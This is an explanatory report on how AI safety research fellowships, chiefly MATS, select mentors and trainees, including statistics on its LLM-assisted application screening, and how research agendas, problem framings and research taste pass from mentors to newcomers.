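# How research fellowships and mentors socialize newcomers into AI safety research agendas

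## What the programmes are and what socialization means

AI safety research tries to understand and prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its researchers entered the field through research fellowships, which fund newcomers, usually for two or three months, to carry out a project under an established researcher, the mentor. The largest and best documented programme is MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London that began in 2021 as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since then, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

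Fellowships teach technique, but many newcomers also first learn there which problems and arguments the field takes seriously and whose judgement it trusts. Sociologists call this kind of learning socialization. Critics of the programmes fear homogenization, a fall in the variety of the field's ideas because a few mentors train so many of its members. They also fear mentor dependence, in which a trainee relies on one person for ideas, project, reference and next job. The people who run the programmes share at least the first worry. When MATS planned its winter 2023–24 cohort of about 60, in a field it estimated at around 500 technical researchers, its staff noted that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field.

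### From application to symposium

*Summer 2022*, a MATS page about an early cohort, now also lists the steps for joining the autumn 2026 cohort. Between 12 May and 7 June, applicants fill in a general application, which takes one or two hours, for one or more tracks. A track is a broad research area. MATS has seven, including empirical work on machine-learning models, theory, policy and governance, and biosecurity. Applicants who pass this stage apply to particular streams within a track and take any coding tests, work tests or interviews those streams require. A stream is a mentor or group of co-mentors together with their trainees. (MATS first called its participants "scholars" and now calls them "fellows"; "trainee" here covers both, as well as participants in other programmes.) Successful applicants have an offer and the name of a likely mentor by early August.

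She works full-time from 28 September to 4 December. MATS pays her $5,000 a month for living expenses, gives her a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and covers her housing, meals and travel.

Her first task is to settle on a project, and how much choice she has depends on the stream. According to the mentors' descriptions in MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of one cybersecurity stream assign the direction and let the trainee choose the tactics. In a stream on agent foundations, here meaning theoretical work on when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, the topic is chosen through discussion, with the aim of settling it by the second week. From then on she meets her mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages in between. She also has a research manager, a MATS employee who coaches trainees alongside the mentor, tracks progress and steps in when a project stalls.

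Halfway through, she hands in a report on her project's threat model (how AI could cause the harm in question), its theory of change (the steps by which the project would reduce that risk), and what she will deliver. The programme also holds seminars two or three times a week and weekly lightning talks, where trainees describe their work to one another. Trainees share an office, and many share housing. At the end she presents her results. Past cohorts did this at a symposium attended by members of the wider field. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists ten spotlight talks for that year's symposium and a poster session covering every project.

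After the symposium, trainees can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which MATS grants based on the mentor's endorsement and a review of the trainee's earlier work. In January 2026 MATS reported that about 75% of trainees continue, and estimated that extensions account for about 60% of all the time people spend in the programme. The typical trainee therefore has most of a year, rather than ten weeks, to absorb the outlook of the people around her.

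### How MATS grew

MATS began as a trial in late 2021, run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to human survival. Its only mentor was Evan Hubinger. Participants learned the field partly through a final exercise, in which each of them wrote a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of research. This was usually a post on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for work on AI alignment. Hubinger picked the posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them.

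The second round, in summer 2022, had more mentors and a longer preparatory period. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative planned four weeks of part-time reading on one research agenda, a two-week "research sprint" to test whether mentor and trainee suited each other, and eight weeks in Berkeley for those who passed. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records grants of $1,008,127 towards it. One reader of the announcement compared the design to doctoral programmes that admit a student to a single laboratory, and proposed two or three shorter sprints with different mentors so that one bad match would not end a trainee's participation. MATS still matches trainees directly to streams, and now likens the application to choosing PhD supervisors.

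According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, the winter 2022–23 round added a Scholar Support team, the forerunner of today's research managers. When Rocket, Gil and colleagues described the fourth round in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, the programme's name no longer included the Stanford initiative's initials. MATS's own counts for six of the cohorts show how the programme has changed in size and shape. The last column is calculated by division.

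| Cohort | Trainees | Mentors | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (as announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of trainees roughly doubled while the number of mentors grew fivefold. The ratio is a poor guide to who supervises whom, so this growth is weaker evidence than it first appears against the fear that a handful of people train everyone. Mentors take different numbers of trainees. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) at Google DeepMind, had ten in winter 2023–24 alone. Many mentors also now share a stream, and the largest, the "megastream", includes researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and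 elsewhere. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the MATS retrospective on winter 2023–24 gives 20 mentors in its summary but names 23.

The autumn 2026 cohort is MATS's first in that season and part of a move to three cohorts a year. It added two tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. The next cohort starts on 19 January 2027.

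### The other programmes

Several other programmes recruit from the same pool, and they differ mainly in how much a mentor determines the work. At one end, ARENA, in London, teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research through a set curriculum, and participants do not join a mentor's agenda. AI Safety Camp is part-time and mostly online, and forms teams around projects proposed by research leads. SPAR, which is also part-time and remote, pairs students and professionals with mentors for a first research project. Kairos, a non-profit that supports university AI safety groups, runs the programme.

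LASR Labs, also in London, puts participants into small supervised teams that write a research paper together. Pivotal offers a research fellowship with individual mentors in London, and ERA does much the same in Cambridge, England. ERA has leaned towards policy. In 2024 a commenter on MATS's retrospective said that two thirds of ERA's fellows worked on governance or technical governance. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) looks for researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences and asks what their disciplines can contribute to AI safety. Companies also run fellowships. The best known is the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work on projects supervised by Anthropic staff.

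People move between these programmes, often from trainee to mentor. According to the biographies in MATS's alumni testimonials, Naci Cankaya had one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS; Joseph Bloom trained under Nanda at MATS and supervised a paper at LASR Labs; and Nina Panickssery trained under Hubinger in 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored for both SPAR and MATS. The research managers listed by MATS include a former SPAR mentor, former AI Safety Camp participants and at least two former MATS trainees. Counting the programmes therefore overstates the number of separate influences on a newcomer.

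### Socialization, agendas, framings and epistemic culture

Socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns a group's knowledge, standards, habits and ranking of people and problems. MATS does not use the word, but it aims at something similar. Its retrospective on winter 2023–24 names three qualities the programme looks for and tries to develop: depth, breadth and taste. Depth is command of a specialism, and breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas. Taste is good judgement about what to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to drop a line of work. A trainee can get much of the first two from a textbook, but taste is harder to write down, and she picks it up largely by watching someone exercise it and hearing which of her ideas that person likes.

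In a testimonial on the MATS site, Thomas Larsen writes that before the programme he was studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning under uncertainty, because he liked mathematics. He had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the problem and let him work on what was most important. MATS chose to display this testimonial, and readers can't tell from it whether the problems he came to find important really were, but it clearly describes a newcomer acquiring a ranking of problems along with skills. Trainees in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported similar gains, rating their own improvement at an average of 1.9 points out of ten for breadth, 1.5 for depth and 1.4 for taste.

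A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over years. For example, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that takes MATS trainees, want a systematic, theoretically grounded way to explain the behaviour of neural networks mechanistically. They look for people with strong mathematics. A trainee there may finish several projects, all part of an agenda that existed before she arrived.

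A problem framing is a more basic view of what the danger from AI is and what would count as progress against it. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS, contrasted two framings in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. In the first, which he thinks attracts most of the field's money and people, the aim is to build an AI system that is safe enough to use and good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development in general. Opponents hold that this can never work, because a system strong enough to help is already strong enough to be dangerous. If a trainee finds that a language model can reliably assist with safety research, that result is progress under the first framing but may be a warning under the second. Each trainee has to put a framing in writing in the mid-programme report, which includes a threat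 model and a theory of change. Kidd describes MATS as something like an index fund of many theories of change, but an individual trainee usually spends the summer working within one or two.

The fourth term, epistemic culture, comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and means the practices and arrangements by which a community produces and certifies knowledge. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared high-energy physicists with molecular biologists and found that they organized work, handled evidence and came to accept results differently, though both were doing laboratory science. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the trainees' research plans, with a median score of 76 out of 100, and audiences scored the final presentations, with no journal referees involved. Trainees also publish papers at academic conferences, so they learn two systems of certification, one run by the AI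 safety community and one shared with the rest of computer science.

### What outsiders have studied

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied Knorr Cetina's idea to the field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organizational practices. According to the summary of a talk Ahmed gave at Princeton CITP, they analysed four sites where those practices are visible: online community-building through web forums and career advising, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

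The article mainly argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, whose members share an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and risks to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the merged community's recruitment and research sustain each other, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research standards, calls the study an ethnography and draws on it to identify a risk of "epistemic monoculture". Evidence from forums and prize competitions can reveal shared habits of thought, but not how many distinct agendas the field pursues or whether that number is falling.

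The four sites do not include mentorship programmes. Career advising comes closest, but an adviser may talk to a newcomer for an hour, while a mentor works with her for months. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who goes from a campus group and online forums to a job building language models, with no fellowship in between. The talk at Princeton also presented unfinished research on the working practices of people in alignment, which is closer to a trainee's daily life.

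No independent ethnography or interview study of an AI safety mentorship programme appears to have been published. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) uses a survey and interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, but its subject is the place of research with human participants in the field. Most of what is known about life inside the programmes comes from the organizations that run them and from trainees, mentors and critics who write in public. The organizations rely partly on their own accounts to recruit and raise money.

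### Selection, socialization and demand

Suppose a trainee leaves a fellowship with the same research agenda and view of the danger as her mentor. The mentor's influence is only one possible explanation. She may have held both before she applied and been accepted partly for that reason, which is selection. She may have arrived undecided and come to agree over months of meetings, which is socialization in the proper sense. Or she may have noticed which topics lead to jobs and stayed with one of them, whatever she privately thinks of it. This is demand, where employers and funders reward similarity.

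A dispute about the winter 2023–24 cohort shows how hard these are to tell apart. In a survey for a careers fair, trainees expressed most interest in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter on the MATS retrospective, who works in AI policy, asked whether this reflected the programme's culture. Kidd answered that most of the cohort were working on agendas for which those companies have world-leading teams; 44% of the trainees' research was on interpretability. Nanda agreed that the preferences were reasonable for people who wanted to stay in their field, which he had found trainees often but not always want. The commenter replied that people may equally choose such research because they want to work at the companies, and that MATS picks both the mentors and the trainees, so it was partly responsible for the cohort's interests. Another participant argued that funding had already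 skewed the applicant pool towards people who would fit in at the companies.

These explanations can all be true at once, and each can work through another. When a mentor employed by Anthropic chooses trainees, the company's needs influence who is selected. A trainee who picks a stream with a job in mind has been influenced by employers' demand before her mentoring begins.

Trainees' before-and-after ratings cannot separate socialization from selection or demand. To isolate selection, a researcher would record applicants' views before admission, then follow both those admitted and those who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups ended up equally close to the mentor's position, the fellowship itself had added little. To isolate demand, a researcher could compare trainees of the same mentor who have secure jobs to return to with those who need a job in the field.

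The remedies also differ by cause. If selection produces the similarity, a programme that wants more variety has to choose different mentors or applicants, and better supervision will change little. If socialization produces it, a second mentor or rotations of the kind proposed in 2022 might help. If demand produces it, a fellowship can do little alone, because employers and funders decide what to reward.

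## How mentors and trainees are selected

MATS selects mentors and trainees through a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, the advisors rate people who want to mentor, mentors pick trainees, and trainees often pick their own projects. MATS described the system in a post about its winter 2024–25 cohort, written mainly by Daniel Filan. The staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on specialists while keeping some oversight of each step. Newcomers therefore usually join agendas that several established researchers have already approved.

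Outside advisors are a fairly recent addition to mentor selection at MATS. In summer 2023, MATS's executive team chose mentors from those who submitted an expression of interest, and it turned down only about two. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS announced that it would set up an advisory board. Competition had grown by the following winter, when 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 trainees, while MATS expected to admit about 80.

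### How advisors rate mentors

For winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. They worked at AI safety non-profits, on the safety teams of large AI companies, at policy think tanks and at grantmaking organizations. Most covered several research areas. Six worked on interpretability, six on control (preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to) or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one on agent foundations.

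Advisors mostly rated applicants whose research they knew. They marked each one from 1 to 10 and suggested how many trainees each should have. They could also state how confident they were and declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four raters, and all but one had at least three. Staff worked mainly from the average mark. They normally accepted anyone at 7 or above and took some applicants between 5 and 7 for the sake of research diversity, partly to offset biases they suspected in their own panel. In neglected areas, they paid special attention to the specialists' marks.

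An average score can hide disagreement among advisors. Suppose, hypothetically, that two advisors give an unusual agenda 9 and two give it 3, while all four give a conventional agenda 6. Both average 6, so staff who want diversity can choose the unusual one. If only one advisor gives it 9 and the other three give it 3, the average drops to 4.5 and the applicant falls below the 5 to 7 band, even though a new line of research may well start with only one supporter. MATS's counts for each track add up to 38 accepted mentors, but it did not report how many of them scored between 5 and 7, so it is hard to know how much variety the rule added.

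MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied, the lowest share of any track, even though half of the advisors worked on interpretability. The advisors therefore do not seem to have simply favoured their own fields. Experts may be strictest about work they know well, or staff may have thought the programme had enough interpretability already.

The ratings also helped decide how many trainees each mentor received. For returning mentors, MATS also considered the views of research managers and former trainees. It made an exception to its timetable for at least one late applicant because that person was "very prominent" in the field. One late applicant, possibly the same person, had only one rater. Some mentors then took fewer trainees than MATS had offered them. Staff gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list, and the cohort ended up with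 77 trainees.

### Anonymous advisors and funders' preferences

MATS said it was publishing its process so that funders and collaborators could trust it, but at first it gave only the number of advisors in each field and the kinds of places they worked. A commenter objected that nobody could check a chain of trust from this summary and asked for names so that particular people would be accountable. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity so that they could be frank without fear of reprisals. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where integrity depends on the journal's editors, and said its own team and main funders filled that role.

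The commenter answered that peer review had not been anonymous for most of the history of science, and suggested letting each advisor choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done something similar with its grant recommenders. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn. The other two had asked not to be named. All ten advised again for summer 2025, along with five new people. Two of the new advisors, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, are known for work on cooperation between AI systems, a subject that only two of the original twelve covered.

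Some of the named advisors had also been mentors, including Nanda, Perez and Sharkey, who all mentored in summer 2023. MATS said it ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves, which suggests that some of them were applying in the same round. That rule prevents the most blatant abuse, and people who have mentored are well placed to judge who else could. Still, established mentors have an unusual say over who joins them, and no conflict-of-interest rule can correct for a shared idea of what good research looks like. Outsiders can see who judged the applicants, but the individual ratings remain private.

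Funders influence the choice of mentors too. In a public exchange about the summer 2023 cohort, a reader worried that MATS was neglecting speculative research. Ryan Kidd replied that the mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He added that MATS largely agreed with those preferences and was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative work. He wrote this before the advisory system existed, and he did not name any mentor whom MATS would otherwise have taken. If MATS and its funders already agree, the funders may rarely need to press for anything.

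Funding also limits the number of trainees. A shortage capped MATS's summer 2023 cohort, so staff had to decide whether an experienced mentor's eighth trainee was worth more than a new mentor's first. In 2024, MATS's donors included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some advisors for winter 2024–25 also came from grantmaking organizations, though MATS did not specify which ones.

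### From 2,200 applicants to about 120 offers

At MATS, mentors used to do nearly all of the trainee selection. In summer 2023, they set their own questions and tasks and accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants. One mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met the required standard. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally before passing some of them to the streams.

The evidence on how this worked comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses are unsigned and sit outside MATS's own site, and MATS does not appear to have confirmed them publicly. Their author evidently had access to application data, since the notes detail faults in the application form, and probably used an AI coding assistant, since the notes cite an instruction file for one. In several places the written conclusions disagree with the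 tables beside them, and this section follows the tables.

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following counts:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
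| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The accompanying text gives about 600 as the number of people who went on to the streams. This probably covers only the empirical track, for which the table gives 638. *Stream–applicant matching*, another of the analyses, counts 1,059 people at the same stage, and the author does not explain the difference.

At the first stage, applicants described their background and chose tracks, and a language model rejected the roughly one in ten who clearly fell short. The model also judged how well each applicant suited particular streams. Mentors could see its advice but made their own decisions. According to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the model had favoured the applicant in 97.7% of the cases where a stream later listed them, only modestly above its 91% rate across all cases. Its stronger recommendations led to a place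 on a stream's list more often than its weaker ones (5.9% against 2.1%).

In the next and largest cut, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and nearly 1,200 people, about 60% of those remaining, were eliminated. Most were eliminated before any mentor had reviewed them. This added a step to the chain of trust that the 2024 description does not mention. Someone at MATS decided what the criteria should be, and mentors chose mostly from the applicants who met them.

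### How the score treats unfamiliar experience

Three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track. For them, the grades produced a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams she applies to. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

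Suppose three applicants each score 80 for research skills, 71 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills, and differ only in where they gained their experience. (These scores are invented and out of 100. The real scores run from 0 to 4.)

| Experience | Research skills | Technical execution | Soft skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.00 | 24.85 | 10.50 | 75.35 |
| Adjacent | 34.00 | 24.85 | 10.50 | 69.35 |
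| Distant | 24.00 | 24.85 | 10.50 | 59.35 |

The applicant with distant experience loses 16 points. Even with perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills, she would reach only 74, still behind the first applicant. A perfect mark for research skills would count for no more than a 60 from someone with direct experience. An ecologist who has run excellent field experiments could therefore lose to a mediocre researcher who has already worked on language models.

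The discount is defensible because the programme lasts about ten weeks, mentors have little time, and someone who knows the methods can start sooner. Skill in one field may also transfer poorly to another. But whether experience counts as direct depends on the streams on offer, which depend on the mentors whom MATS and its advisors have approved. Experience relevant only to an agenda without a mentor doesn't count as direct. The discount therefore favours people who resemble the existing field and compounds any narrowness in the choice of mentors.

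*Are the composite weights right?* calls the three relevance values "essentially optimal". This claim rests on a test of which values best predicted whether a stream would list an applicant, so it could show only that the discount imitates mentors' preferences, not whether people with distant experience do worse research. The test also covered only values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, which left out the case of no discount. The sample consisted of people who had already reached the streams, 65 of whom made a list.

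MATS chose the other weights by judgement too. Fitting them to the streams' decisions instead raised the weight on research skills slightly to 57%, raised mathematics from 7% to 23%, and cut machine-learning engineering from 17.5% to zero. The fitted weights predicted the decisions only a little better, and with so few successful applicants, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the scores of applicants in the empirical track who made a mentor's list with the scores of those who did not. Among applicants who reached the streams, a randomly chosen listed applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across the whole track the figure is 82%, but this is partly circular because applicants with low scores seldom reached a mentor.

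The author also recommends a minimum score, around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, arguing that people below it have essentially no chance. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. About 33 of the 130 people who made a list were in the bottom 40%, and 19% of everyone in the lowest tenth made a list. A minimum at the 40th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

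### What mentors look for

Mentors' rankings of applicants varied widely in how closely they matched the central score. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the two rankings for 25 streams, using a correlation that is 1 if a stream ranked applicants in the same order as the score and −1 if it reversed that order. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Some of this spread is noise, because most of these streams listed only five to ten people, but mentors who work on very different problems would also be expected to prefer different applicants.

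*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the streams into families to find out what each family values. Interpretability streams strongly favoured mathematics and research skills. Control and oversight streams leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. Streams that test models for dangerous capabilities had no strong preference for any technical skill, and applicants with better marks for soft skills did slightly worse with them. (The paper's text describes control streams as penalizing mathematics, but its table has a small positive figure.) Since mathematics makes up only 7% of the central score, a strong mathematician with little engineering experience could be screened out before reaching the interpretability mentors most likely to want her.

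Some applicants took other routes. MATS advanced 14 people for doing very well on a coding test, and another 133 because the language model rated them as suited to particular streams. Nanda ran his own selection process. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traces 23 of his trainees who also went through the general process. Fourteen of them did not pass the scoring stage, but 8 of those 14 still made a stream's list, possibly Nanda's own. Five of the 9 who passed also made a list. In this small group, the central score did not predict whether a mentor would want someone.

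Matching also depended on the applicants' choices. Of the 108 people who accepted offers, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Comparing these 24 with the people who got their first choice could help separate socialization from selection. If both groups end up equally committed to their mentor's agenda, a prior preference for the agenda can't be the whole explanation. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

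### What predicts getting in

Applicants with contacts in the field are much more likely to be selected. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization made a stream's list, against 7.2% of the rest. Among applicants who reached the streams, references added much less information. The author describes such a reference as the easiest available sign that a person is already "in the field", and recommends drawing reviewers' attention to it. Referees may well know who is good, but the recommendation would also help people who have already had a job, a mentor or a fellowship in AI safety, and most newcomers have not.

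Applicants' views also matter. MATS asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order, then gave each answer a theory-of-change score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth on this score made a stream's list, compared with 15.1% in the highest fifth. The paper does not include the reference ordering or explain who set it. An applicant could score well because she agrees with the field's priorities or has read enough to know the expected answer.

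The same table implies that about 59% of the people who made a list came from the top two fifths. This is fairly direct evidence of selection on problem framing, meaning that many trainees arrive with a view of the risks close to the programme's own. It is less clear how far MATS used the answers to turn people away, because the theory-of-change score is not part of the empirical formula and high scorers may have other strengths.

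The author suggests that the theory-of-change score matters mostly before applicants reach the streams. The figures only partly support this. If we again compare random pairs, the person who made a list has the higher score 65% of the time among all applicants, and 61% among empirical applicants who reached the streams. Mentors therefore also seem to favour either the views that score highly or some other quality common among people who hold them.

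Returning applicants were also more likely to succeed. About a quarter of applicants had applied to an earlier cohort, and *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2% of them made a list, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the streams in the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. The paper describes the gap as narrowing, which is true of the ratio, but the difference in percentage points grew from 9.0 to 11.3. Perhaps only stronger applicants try again, or perhaps rejected applicants learn what the programme selects for before reapplying. If the second explanation is right, some socialization happens before admission, without a mentor.

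The central review does not seem to have changed the balance between men and women. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women passed in summer 2026. Women had done slightly better than men in two of the three previous cohorts and slightly worse in the other. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### What predicts mentors' later ratings

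The qualities that help people get in are not always the ones mentors later reward. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, in which applicants took the same commercial coding test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time. But the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings during the programme was close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). In all three cohorts, people with higher coding scores got slightly lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission.

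The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence is weaker than it looks because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, many of whom had done well on the test. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professional scores the most points. Small differences in coding scores among admitted trainees probably matter little. These figures don't show whether MATS could admit people with much lower scores without drawbacks.

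References from people in AI safety are similarly weak predictors of how trainees will do. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only the cohort immediately before summer 2026. Mentors gave trainees with such a reference an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others, and the reference added no predictive value beyond the central reviewers' own scores. A referee in the field may help an applicant get into MATS without telling the program much about how they will do there.

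According to the overview, application details explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentors' ratings, but the table in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives higher figures for two of the three cohorts (8%, 34% and 26%). Each figure is based on fewer than 70 trainees, and a model fitted to so few people tends to explain more of the variation among them than it would among new trainees. The lack of ratings for rejected applicants has the opposite effect, because a selected group has less variation to explain. The figures establish only that much of what mentors later rate highly is hard to see in advance, or depends on the project and the match with the mentor.

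The most consistent predictor was the central reviewers' assessment of an applicant's publications. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that applicants who scored higher on it tended to get higher ratings during the programme and publish more afterwards. Selecting on this assessment favours people who already know how to do research. MATS also tried to measure research taste directly, with a two-part test that about 400 applicants took. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the first part slightly improved predictions of mentors' choices, but the gain could have been due to chance. Applicants may therefore already need some of the abilities that mentors are supposed to cultivate.

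No one could yet check the summer 2026 score against performance in the programme. The nearest substitute was a work test designed by Anthropic, which 87 applicants took. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the score and the test results, with wide uncertainty, in a group that MATS had already filtered heavily. The previous cohort had a partial central review, and mentors rated its trainees about the same as earlier ones, with an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

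## How an agenda and a problem framing pass from mentor to trainee

A mentor can pass on a list of open problems, a set of methods, a sense of which results matter, and a view of what makes AI dangerous. A trainee may well accept one of these and reject another. She could, for instance, learn a mentor's software tools in a week and never share his estimate of the risk. Trainees also tend to pick up each one at a different step of the programme, from the application form to the extension.

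### Application questions and the choice of project

Many applicants see a mentor's list of problems before they are admitted. Neel Nanda asks applicants to his interpretability stream to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He gives them a long list of suggested problems, examples of past applications that succeeded, and a folder of papers, tutorials and blog posts. They may work on something else, but he tells them he will be more excited by applications that match his interests. The task matters a lot because he holds no interviews, as he explained in a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant's account.

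The people he rejects have therefore also spent a day or two on interpretability research, with his standards to refer to. Some have told him they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career. Other mentors set their own questions, and MATS (2025) warned applicants for that summer that these "can be quite hard". MATS also expected successful applicants who had not taken an introductory alignment course to complete one before they started, so most trainees arrived with a similar overview of the field.

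The next step is to choose a project. In winter 2023–24, according to MATS, mentors most often "shaped" their trainees' projects, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. In the megastream, as MATS described it for summer 2026, Anthropic runs a pitch session where dozens of researchers present projects they would like to supervise. Trainees can pitch ideas too. They have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, and they start on their assigned project in the second week. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone.

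A trainee at this session quickly learns what several dozen established researchers think is worth doing this year, but hears much less about problems that none of them wants to supervise.

Of the four things, the list of problems is probably the easiest to resist, because rival lists are in print and a trainee can propose her own project. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, so it gives a reader more than one mentor's priorities. A trainee's mentor still has to agree to supervise the project she proposes. One team of mentors at New York University, for example, invited trainees to propose projects that matched a mentor's interests.

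### Methods and solved problems

Trainees learn methods partly by studying problems that other people have already solved. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such problems exemplars, and argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1969 postscript that students learn a science largely by working through them. A physics student who has only memorized that force equals mass times acceleration can do little with the formula. After she has applied it to a falling weight, a pendulum and a planet's orbit, she can see which of these an unfamiliar system resembles. She also learns which questions physicists ask and what a finished answer looks like, even if no textbook states either as a rule.

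Nanda's training for winter 2023–24 worked in much this way. Thirty people joined a month-long online course before the main programme. They watched him do research live, programmed in pairs, and read four papers in groups:

- *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* takes apart very small language models with at most two layers.
- The paper on indirect object identification traces how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, works out which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something.
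- *Toy Models of Superposition* uses tiny artificial networks to study how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons.
- *Towards Monosemanticity* applies a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components, which researchers hope will each have a clear meaning.

All four papers study small or old models, and they treat an account of a network's parts and what each part does as a good result. A newcomer could absorb that standard without anyone stating it. The participants then spent two weeks working in pairs on their own research projects. Nanda chose ten participants to continue, based mainly on these projects, so they all had good reason to produce work that met his standards.

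A trainee can resist a method by testing it against a simpler one on the same problem. Nanda's course included a discussion group on whether interpretability is useful at all. Even so, someone who has just spent a month learning a technique will probably look for problems that suit it.

### Weekly meetings and research taste

In winter 2023–24, the median trainee estimated spending only two hours a week communicating with their mentor, and the average estimate was three. Yet 38% of trainees named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme.

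Nanda offers a plausible explanation. He mainly lends his trainees research taste, which takes years to develop but little time to use. An experienced researcher may see in five minutes that an experiment can't settle the question, while a newcomer might need a month to find out. Nanda applies the term to any open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to chase next. Taste develops slowly because, although a trainee learns within hours or days whether an experiment worked, it may take months or longer to learn whether the project was a good idea. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, similarly suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or running a start-up.

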